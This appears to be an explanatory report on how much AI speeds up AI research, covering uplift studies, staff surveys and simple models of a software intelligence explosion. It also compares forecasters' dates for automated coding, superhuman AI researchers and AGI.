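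In the 2026 follow-up, developers were 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, depending on the group. METR (2026) thinks this is probably an underestimate. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had left tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI, and those are likely the tasks where AI helps most. The study probably also missed many of the heaviest AI users. METR expects both problems to worsen as AI improves, so trials with a no-AI group may become less informative as the effect grows.

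METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by giving everybody AI and the same task. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing model). METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8x speed-up.

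That figure is the gain from one model to another, so it isn't directly comparable to the 1.04 to 1.2 from the developer trial. If Opus 4.6 already sped up this work, the total uplift from Fable 5 over working without AI is higher than 1.8. But running time is easy for a computer to measure, and AI tends to do best on tasks of this kind. A single task in a pilot also can't show how much faster a whole research project would go.

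### What employees report

Anthropic's employees give much higher figures. In a survey about Mythos Preview, they estimated their productivity gain at about four times. By October 2026, they estimated on average in informal Slack polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. METR treats the polls, in which people voted with emoji, as very loose evidence.

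Even if the fourfold figure was accurate, overall progress would be only about 1.5 to 1.7 times faster in Cotra's simple model. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement when it released Mythos Preview that its overall research uplift was "well short of" two. A twelvefold figure would make progress 2.2 to 2.6 times faster, a little above METR's estimate. Cotra finds it striking that the staff figure is so close to the tenfold uplift from the calculation. The match is weak support, though, because the poll is informal and the calculation could easily be off by a factor of two.

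People can also be right about their speed and still overestimate how much more they achieve. A METR (2026) survey of AI users therefore asked separately about speed, meaning how long tasks take, and value, meaning how useful the work is to the person's team or managers. Kwa suggests that AI might make people more than 20 times as fast at writing low-stakes code that nobody would have bothered to write before, but that this code might be only 5–20% as valuable as normal code. At 20 times the speed, they would produce one to four times as much value per hour as before.

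Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises Anthropic for publishing the fourfold figure without saying whether the company believes it. It asks Anthropic to give a precisely defined estimate of its own, such as how much faster each person would have to work to have the same effect as the AI, or to leave the survey out. Redwood Research guessed, with low confidence, that this kind of speed-up was about 1.55 times. It would also prefer an outside body to run the surveys.

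METR had found similar faults in an earlier Anthropic survey, about Opus 4.6. In its review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mainly because of other evidence.

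## Would AI that improves AI cause runaway progress?

The doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic could be a one-off gain or the start of a self-reinforcing process. Progress would keep accelerating, even with no new chips or staff, if better AI sped up research more than the rising difficulty of finding new ideas slowed it down. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. Published estimates disagree on whether this condition is met. The main dispute is whether AI systems doing research could make up for a fixed supply of chips for running experiments.

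Machines that can design better machines would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that they "unquestionably" would. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rising difficulty of making further improvements could slow progress, even in a company with no human researchers left.

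### A small model of the loop

Let *S* be the level of AI software, defined so that doubling *S* lets the same chips do twice as much research work. If the number of chips is fixed, research effort is proportional to *S*, and the whole model fits in one line:

growth rate of S = k × S^(a − b)

The constant *k* sets the starting speed. The exponent *a* measures the return to more effort, so doubling the effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^a. This exponent is usually below 1 because people or AI systems working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *b* measures how much harder new ideas become to find, so each doubling of *S* divides the growth rate by 2^b. Progress accelerates if *a* exceeds *b*.

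Suppose *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.5. Each doubling of *S* then raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.1, or 1.07, and the next doubling takes 93% as long. If the first takes 4 months, the time for all of them together is

4 + 3.73 + 3.48 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.933) ≈ 60 months

In theory, *S* doubles infinitely many times within five years and so grows without limit. If *a* is 0.4 instead, each doubling takes 7% longer than the one before, so software keeps improving forever, but more and more slowly.

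The two cases would be hard to tell apart at first with noisy data. The first three doublings take 4, 3.7 and 3.5 months in the accelerating case and 4, 4.3 and 4.6 months in the slowing one. But a thousandfold improvement takes 30 months in the accelerating case and 56 months in the slowing one.

Whether progress becomes explosive also depends on how fast it starts. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson defines an explosion as a gain of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. If *S* stands for that gain, the accelerating case takes 41 months to reach it. It would meet Davidson's definition only if the first doubling took about five weeks instead of four months.

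Nobody in this debate expects *S* to reach infinity. The 60-month date only marks a point by which the formula must have stopped working. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists several limits that might level off growth, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and the available training data. Some parts of the software have little room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, which can improve by a factor of two at most. Other parts have improved by orders of magnitude and may still improve a great deal.

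*S* also measures how efficiently AI does research, not how intelligent it is. Ord points out that even unlimited computing power might not make today's methods good at work with no clear way to score the results. A software explosion could therefore end with AI still worse than people at some things.

### Is the return to research high enough?

Researchers estimate *a*/*b* from history. If software efficiency has grown at a steady rate while research effort also grew, the extra effort must have just offset the extra difficulty, so

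a/b = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold a year and growth in research staff of about 2.4-fold a year. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, a ratio of 1.07.

Others have used different fields. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess in 2024, and Davidson and Tom Houlden studied computer vision for *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, covered both computer vision and language models. Daniel Eth and Davidson compared several fields in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Tadepalli collected the results:

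| Estimate | Data | Central a/b | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |

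Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one range is entirely above it. The data behind these estimates are poor. Ho and Whitfill warn that their measures of both research inputs and outputs are very imperfect. Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI's findings that training efficiency doubled every 16 months for image recognition systems but every 25 days for the video game Dota. For language models they chose a doubling time of six months, roughly halfway between an estimate for training and a faster one for running costs. The faster estimate also includes the effects of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. A critic of Davidson and Houlden's paper objected that half the inputs to one of its estimates came from asking five AI company employees to guess.

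Tadepalli's more basic objection is that the one-line model treats enough copies of a weak researcher as a replacement for a brilliant one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do the work of the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates efficiency, which adds AI labour, from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Both have to improve fast enough for runaway progress. If only efficiency improves, progress is still limited by the tasks that humans have to do, and if only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks.

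Using METR's time horizons to estimate capability, Tadepalli finds a return of 3.45 (95% interval: 0.60 to 8.22), well above the threshold of 1. The return for efficiency is 1.07, as shown in the table. Both returns are high enough in 49% of 200,000 simulations, only the capability return in another 37%, and only the efficiency return in 7%. Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

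Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the loop already sustains itself. On their figures, a tenfold gain in software efficiency adds about 15 ECI points. They assume that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes *a*/*b* equal to 1, so the next tenfold gain takes ten times the effort. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a model 15 points better raises research effort about tenfold, or roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. Even if AI made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive over that period, as its staff survey suggests, their productivity would have risen only 9% per point.

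This result depends heavily on the estimates used. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a newer estimate, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that all software improvements together have raised efficiency tenfold a year. If so, 15 points would only need to triple research effort, and a fourfold gain would be more than enough. But the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it covers only labour. Under the square-root formula that Cotra uses, four times the labour with the same computing power only doubles research effort, which would again be too little. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

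### What if the experiments need more chips?

If the supply of chips for experiments is fixed, a growing AI workforce may have more ideas than it can test.

When *S* doubles, AI labour doubles but the computing power for experiments does not, so under the square-root formula research effort rises only 1.41-fold. This halves *a*. In the accelerating case, *a* falls from 0.6 to 0.3, well below *b*, so each doubling takes 15% longer than the last and the explosion never starts.

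In the square-root formula, more labour always helps at least a little. If labour is a poorer replacement for computing power, progress also hits a speed limit. Economists often describe this with the formula

pace = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *K* is computing power for experiments and *L* is research labour, both set to 1 today. The number ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the square root. If ρ is negative and *K* stays at 1, no amount of labour can raise the pace above 2^(−1/ρ) times today's.

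| ρ | Pace with 2× the labour | Pace with 100× the labour | Maximum pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41× | 10× | no limit |
| −0.2 | 1.40× | 6× | 32× |
| −0.4 | 1.38× | 4× | 6× |
| −1 | 1.33× | 2× | 2× |

In a post that Davidson quotes, Epoch AI used this formula to argue against a software explosion. One study of American manufacturing found a value equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4, and Epoch AI argued that bottlenecks this strong would end an explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. As progress nears its maximum pace, extra labour no longer offsets the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. With *b* at 0.5, each doubling would then take about 41% longer than the last.

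Epoch AI acknowledged that it knew of no good estimate for AI research itself. Whitfill and Wu (2025) have since tried to produce one in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, but their assumptions lead to opposite answers. Labour easily replaces computing power in their main model, but hardly at all in a version where experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu say their data on research computing and wages are limited, so their paper does not settle which version is right.

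### Davidson's case for a fast rise

Eth and Davidson argue that progress would jump as soon as AI could do all AI research. A company could then run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so the first doubling would take much less time than a doubling does today. If *a*/*b* is also above 1, progress would keep accelerating, and much more capable systems could follow within months.

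Davidson has several replies to the objection about chips. Studies of manufacturing typically cover changes in the ratio of labour to capital of about a factor of two, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. These studies also count additional workers but not smarter or faster ones. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the company's best instead of its median employee, and their median guess was six times. Economies also tend to find ways around shortages in the long run, which moves ρ towards zero, and Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

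Davidson also thinks the implied speed limits are too low. He finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers could not speed up software progress even tenfold, since they could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and optimise every part of the code. On this basis he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. But this estimate rests on his own judgement and conversations with researchers, so it gives someone who finds a low limit believable little reason to change their mind.

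His best argument is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. In the model, *K* then grows along with *L*, *a* goes back up to 0.6 and progress accelerates again.

Sceptics answer that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest training runs, and that a fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of these, however good the software is. Davidson points out that software progress did not slow down over the past ten years, even though the number of such experiments fell because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips.

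However, the largest models were growing throughout those years, and this growth may have produced much of the software progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found gains of 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Epoch AI suggests that a few methods that work better at larger scales may explain much of the measured improvement. If the models stopped growing, that part of the improvement would stop too, and historical estimates of *a*/*b* would be too high for a world with a fixed supply of chips. Epoch AI also thinks that some earlier analyses underestimated software progress, which would make those estimates too low.

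Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* identifies a key question, whether the important improvements carry over from small models to large ones. Davidson's argument works if they do, because AI researchers can then make most of their discoveries with little compute, but it fails if researchers can only find the improvements on huge models.

In 2025 Davidson very tentatively put the chance of an explosion, by his demanding definition, at 10–40%. He expected chip shortages to matter little at first and much more later. The table supports this only if ρ is close to zero. With 100 times the labour, the pace is 10 times today's if ρ is zero, 6 times if ρ is −0.2, and 4 times if ρ is −0.4.

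### Retraining and the slower loops

AI companies can use some improvements immediately, but others require training a new model, which can take months. Eth and Davidson reply that better software also shortens training. A three-month run takes six weeks once training is twice as efficient. However, if a company uses the whole gain to finish training sooner, the resulting model is no better than it would have been.

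Ord shows that this delay rules out unlimited growth by a fixed date, which would require an infinite number of trips around the loop before then. If each trip takes at least a month, at most 60 fit into the 60 months of the worked example, so *S* stays finite however much each trip adds, though it could still become enormous. Ord thinks the most plausible course is that progress accelerates as AI shortens the loop, settles into faster but steady exponential growth once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally levels off.

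The loops through which AI could improve AI vary widely in length. An AI agent can rewrite the software around its own model in seconds, but Ord expects such gains to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change. By contrast, designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

*Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes the software loop from two hardware loops, in which AI can design better chips or help to build more of them. Ord describes an early version of the chip design loop by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If AI did the work of doubling chip speeds, and ran on the faster chips, a first doubling that took two years would be followed by one that took a year, then one that took six months, and speed would become infinite after four years. In practice, each generation of chips has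 needed more labour and capital than the last, and there is a limit to how fast a factory can switch to a new design.

Cunningham and colleagues add a financial loop that is already operating. Better models bring in more revenue, which buys more chips and data for the next models. They expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop, but these loops could relieve the chip shortage that might otherwise end a software explosion.

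The type of feedback loop affects how power is distributed. A software explosion could happen inside one company within months, using chips it already has. An explosion that depended on new chips would involve equipment makers, factories and power suppliers, which would give other companies and governments more time to notice and respond.

### Which measurement would decide?

According to Tadepalli, the most useful thing to measure is how fast software efficiency improves at the leading companies. Knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty in the simulations, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. But Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training, so this measurement alone cannot settle the dispute between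 Davidson and Epoch AI.

To find out how much extra labour alone speeds up software progress, a company would have to hold its research chips fixed and give teams very different amounts of labour. Cunningham and colleagues propose randomised trials like this, using AI labour to keep the cost down. As a cheaper option, they suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

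Doubling the labour would provide little evidence about a speed limit, however. In the table above, it raises the pace 1.41-fold if ρ is 0 and 1.38-fold if ρ is −0.4, and no realistic trial or survey could detect that difference. With 100 times the labour, the pace would be 10 times today's if ρ is 0 and 4 times if ρ is −0.4. No company can hire 100 times as many people for a trial, but it could run 100 times as many AI agents. It would also have to test the resulting improvements on full-size models, because gains that appear only on small ones would make the bottleneck look weaker than it is.

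OpenAI may already have made a change of about this size. In July 2026, it reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. But without a comparison group, we cannot tell from this figure how much faster OpenAI's software improved as a result.

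## When do forecasters expect the milestones, and why do they differ?

Nobody has run an experiment that shows how much AI progress speeds up further AI research, so forecasters must rely on trends and judgement. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027. In a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo that month, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave 2040 as his median for full automation (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel, 2026). The dates are 13 years apart partly because they refer to different events. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree most about how likely a software intelligence explosion is.

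### How the AI Futures Model turns data into a date

The AI Futures Project's model simulates progress at a leading AI company in three stages. First, AI takes over more of the coding until it qualifies as an Automated Coder (AC). Next, the AI's research taste improves until the company has a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). After that, AI improves AI without human help.

Many of the inputs are uncertain, such as the future supply of chips or how quickly new ideas become harder to find, so the AI Futures Project gives each one a range. A computer picks a value from each range, calculates one possible future, and repeats this many times. The forecast is the spread of arrival dates across these futures. Only some of the ranges come from data, and the project describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

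One of the hardest inputs to estimate is how capable AI must be to replace a company's programmers. Since August 2026 the model has had three ways of estimating this, known as anchors:

- The time horizon anchor extends METR's trend to the horizon at which AI could do all the coding.
- The coding uplift anchor extends the speed-up that AI gives software engineers to the level expected of an AC.
- The revenue anchor extends the leading developer's revenue, which rises with its ECI score, to the amount the authors think it would earn once it had an AC.

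Each author decides how much weight to give each anchor, and the model combines the results. All three anchors have weaknesses. Nobody knows what time horizon an AC would need. The uplift needed is easier to estimate, but today's uplift is hard to measure. Revenue is easier to observe, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power the company uses to serve customers. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the authors expected growth to slow and assumed five- to sevenfold a year.

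All three anchors gave nearly the same date for an AC, which struck Kokotajlo and made him slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than three separate forecasters reaching the same date would be, because he chose the inputs for all three anchors himself. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but they acknowledge that they may still have leaned towards values that confirmed their existing views.

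Some other models estimate the computing power AGI needs by comparison with the human brain. In December 2025, one of these, Epoch AI's GATE, predicted AGI in 2034 with its median settings. An older model by Tom Davidson, updated with recent data, predicted AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### Kokotajlo's uplift forecast, step by step

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also includes a simple version of the uplift method that needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made software engineers twice as fast, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an AC would correspond to an uplift of 20.

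The gain is the uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. It therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

doublings needed = log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.25

time needed = 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

With mid-August 2026 as the starting point, an AC arrives in May 2028. Before then, uplift reaches 3 in January 2027, 5 in June, 9 in November and 17 in April 2028.

Anthropic's staff surveys suggest faster growth. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4 with Claude Mythos Preview about seven months later. The gain above 1 therefore grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The authors lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually capable for its release date. At that rate, an AC arrives after 15 months, in November 2027. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months, partly in deference to Eli Lifland and another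 researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who both had the impression that growth was slower.

Lifland and colleagues point out that employees probably overestimate their uplift, but that this would distort the doubling time only if the bias had grown. Some of the apparent growth may also come from a change of method, because the earlier survey covered heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and gave a median, whereas the later figure is a geometric mean.

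The table shows how the date moves when one input changes and the others stay at Kokotajlo's values.

| Input changed | Doublings needed | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 4.25 | November 2027 |
| Uplift today is 4, as in Anthropic's survey | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.2, the top of the range in METR's 2026 trial | 6.6 | May 2029 |
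| Uplift at AC is 32, the full model's median | 5.0 | September 2028 |

The two figures for today's uplift give dates 20 months apart. Raising the AC threshold from 20 to 32 delays the forecast date by less than four months, which is one reason the authors prefer uplift to time horizons.

One reader of the August update questioned whether a speed-up can show that AI is ready to replace people. Engineers might work 20 times as fast with AI even if the AI could make no progress without them. The full model partly addresses this by accounting for whether AI alone could do every kind of coding task, but the simple version does not. The full model also includes the help that AI gives to research before an AC arrives, which makes the forecast date earlier. Kokotajlo's overall median in August was November 2027, six months earlier than the simple version's date.

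### From *AI 2027* to November 2026

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. Astral Codex Ten suggested reading it as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five futures would be slower. The model behind the scenario gave dates in 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than an AC. Lifland distrusted that result and put his own median at 2030.

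The group's medians for an AC have since moved a long way:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | New model with less speed-up from partial automation |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in METR's time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Uplift and revenue added as anchors |
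| November 2026 | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The November entries follow from the forecast for a SAR, since a SAR must also pass the test for an AC.

In December 2025, the group's new model forecast full coding automation three to five years later than its old model had. The forecast changed mostly because the group corrected how it modelled AI's contribution to research, and to a lesser extent because of new evidence about AI. Kokotajlo felt that full coding automation could not be more than five years away, but he largely deferred to the model.

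Four months later, in response to METR's new measurements, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an AC would need, from three years of work to one. On a plain exponential trend, that change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. So his new judgement about what an AC requires accounts for around a third of the shift in his forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028.

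In August Kokotajlo also took account of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), which put real progress at 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to about 75%. Brendan Halstead published a forecast with them for the first time, and his median for an AC was January 2029.

The November revision was much larger. Using METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at less than 4%. He had also given a SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now every author thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027.

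They had reached the new date for a SAR in several ways:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each ECI point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |
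| Keep only the full model's simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The last method kept only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by about 1.7 times by November 2026. The median date for a SAR in those simulations was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May made the median date later.

This method assumes that the surprise shows which of the model's futures is the real one. But when an event happens that the model gave less than a 4% chance, the model or the measurement of the event may be wrong. The authors accept that the model went wrong somewhere but had not worked out where. The simpler methods avoid some of this problem, but they all draw on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic. If Anthropic's progress was unusual, or METR overestimated AI's share of it, several of these dates would be too early. But at least three of the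 simpler methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, which could make their dates too late.

The largest delay and the largest acceleration in the group's forecasts both came from changes in its estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all of it. In December 2025 the group decided that it had overestimated this speed-up. In November 2026 METR's assessment suggested that the speed-up was already large. Measuring it better would probably do more to stabilise the forecasts than further work on time horizons.

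### What other forecasters expect

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI with human feedback, is among the forecasters with the earliest dates. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. Patel had already described changing his own mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), writing that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

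Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). Earlier in 2026 he said three to five, although news outlets disagree about his previous figures. In an interview, his co-founder Shane Legg gave a 50% chance by 2028 of "minimal AGI", which The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* defines as an AI agent that can handle the mental tasks most people typically do. In November 2026 Digg reported a higher, provisional figure of 65% before 2028 (*Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*).

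| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | SAR | Probably in 2027, without a slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | 35–65% before 2028, without a slowdown |
| Paul Christiano | AI much better than humans at almost everything | About 1 in 3 by November 2027, without a slowdown |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI as good as the best humans at AI research | Within a couple of years, possibly months |
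| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Shane Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Ege Erdil | An intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
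| Metaculus and Manifold, December 2025 | AGI | 50% by 2030 |

The last row combines forecasts from two websites where the public predicts future events. It is nearly a year older than METR's assessment of Anthropic, so it cannot reflect that evidence. The 2023 survey of AI researchers is now mainly of historical interest. Its results depended on how the questions were worded as well as how the milestone was defined. Respondents gave very different answers depending on whether the survey asked for the chance of a milestone by a given year or the year by which the milestone would have a given chance.

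### Different milestones

Hassabis, Legg and Erdil all work at Google DeepMind, but their headline dates range from before 2028 to 2040. Much of this spread exists because they are forecasting different things. Hassabis has proposed a demanding test for AGI, in which a system trained only on knowledge from before 1912 would have to derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Legg's minimal AGI would not have to make discoveries of that kind. He expects that three to six years after minimal AGI there will be what he calls full AGI, which could make exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories.

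If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, Legg's gap of three to six years would put full AGI between late 2030 and late 2033. Full AGI is close to Hassabis's milestone, so Legg's date for it would be later than Hassabis's, even though Legg's headline date is earlier. However, Legg gave that gap in the older interview and may have shortened it since.

Mowshowitz adds that people use "timelines" for events other than capability milestones, such as the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

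### How much to trust a trend

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project disagree even though they use the same milestone definitions and the same model. In August, Kokotajlo's middle 80% for an AC ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Lifland chose different inputs, then moved the model's dates later to allow for errors in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Halstead made a similar correction, lowering the model's 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 to 60% because 70% seemed too confident.

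Patel relies on the trend in mathematics. He writes that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but that in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. He thinks AI research will suit AI even better, because a company only needs to know that a training method works, whereas mathematicians also want new concepts and theories. For example, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas has argued to him that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier by combining existing ideas.

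Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without that ability. A stronger objection to the analogy is that checking a proof takes little computing power, while testing whether a training method works on the largest models can take a great deal. The analogy therefore supports a forecast that AI will be good at research, but it doesn't help settle the dispute about chips.

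Naam gives little weight to benchmark trends of any kind, because of the gap between them and results on ordinary work.

### Belief in the feedback loop

Erdil puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion in the next three years at 10–20%, because he thinks the evidence is too weak to support a higher figure. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Both expect AI to keep improving, but Kokotajlo thinks progress will probably accelerate greatly once research is fully automated, which he thinks is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027.

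METR's assessment greatly shortened Davidson's estimate of the time until AI can do all AI research, but only moderately raised his estimate of the chance that progress would then accelerate to superintelligence. He divides the feedback loop behind such an acceleration into three links: better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He finds that the evidence mainly strengthens the first link, and a shortage of chips could still weaken the second.

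Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, but only if each improvement makes the next one come faster. Mowshowitz argues that small differences in how quickly progress accelerates can lead to very different dates, so he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown.

Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo, despite their different dates, both consider even a 20% chance high enough that society needs a workable plan. For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, a large online games store, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. If AI has achieved no more than Erdil predicts by the end of 2027, that would count against Kokotajlo's view, though not decisively, since he gives a substantial chance to later dates.

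### Obstacles between research and everything else

A forecaster can also accept that a SAR is close and still doubt that TED-AI will soon follow. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that METR's assessment contains no evidence about this step, because it covers only the automation of AI research. Skeptics have long said that this step would be slow for other reasons, such as the difficulty of collecting data in fields outside AI. Anyone who held that view before November has no reason to drop it now.

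Suppose two people both give a SAR a 60% chance of arriving in 2027. If it does, the first person gives TED-AI a 70% chance of following by the end of that year, and the second gives it 10%. They therefore put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 42% and 6%. The first forecast is within the AI Futures Project's range and the second is far below it, even though they agree about the SAR.

Kokotajlo replies that automated research would quickly remove today's limitations, such as the large amount of data that models need to learn something new. Patel shares some of the doubts about current models. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work, and says he has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities. His forecast for every field depends on automated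 AI research first producing much better models.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project adjust their model's results to account for unknown obstacles. In August, Halstead assumed a 25% chance that an unmodelled delay would make the step from AC to TED-AI take at least six months. Halstead also capped the length of this step in many simulations, because the model leaves out AI's contribution to designing and making chips. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of an AC, and a 60% chance within three years. These adjustments are judgements, and critics with different experience could reasonably make very different ones.

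### Who makes the forecasts

Company leaders know about models that the public has not seen, but they also have an incentive to predict rapid progress, because the prospect of AGI helps them raise money, recruit researchers and win customers. Kanchwala reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in January 2025 that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, which means by some point between January 2027 and January 2028.

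AI company leaders have an incentive to exaggerate, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that they had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated progress by more than AI experts had, so forecasters outside the industry were not necessarily more accurate.

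Independent forecasters are also self-selected. People who think AGI is many decades away have little reason to spend months modelling its arrival. Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that building such a detailed model only made sense for somebody who already considered AGI a serious possibility. Some forecasters also want to change policy, and an early date makes their case more urgent. Christiano runs a safety research organisation and recently joined OpenAI's board, though he gave his forecast as a private citizen.

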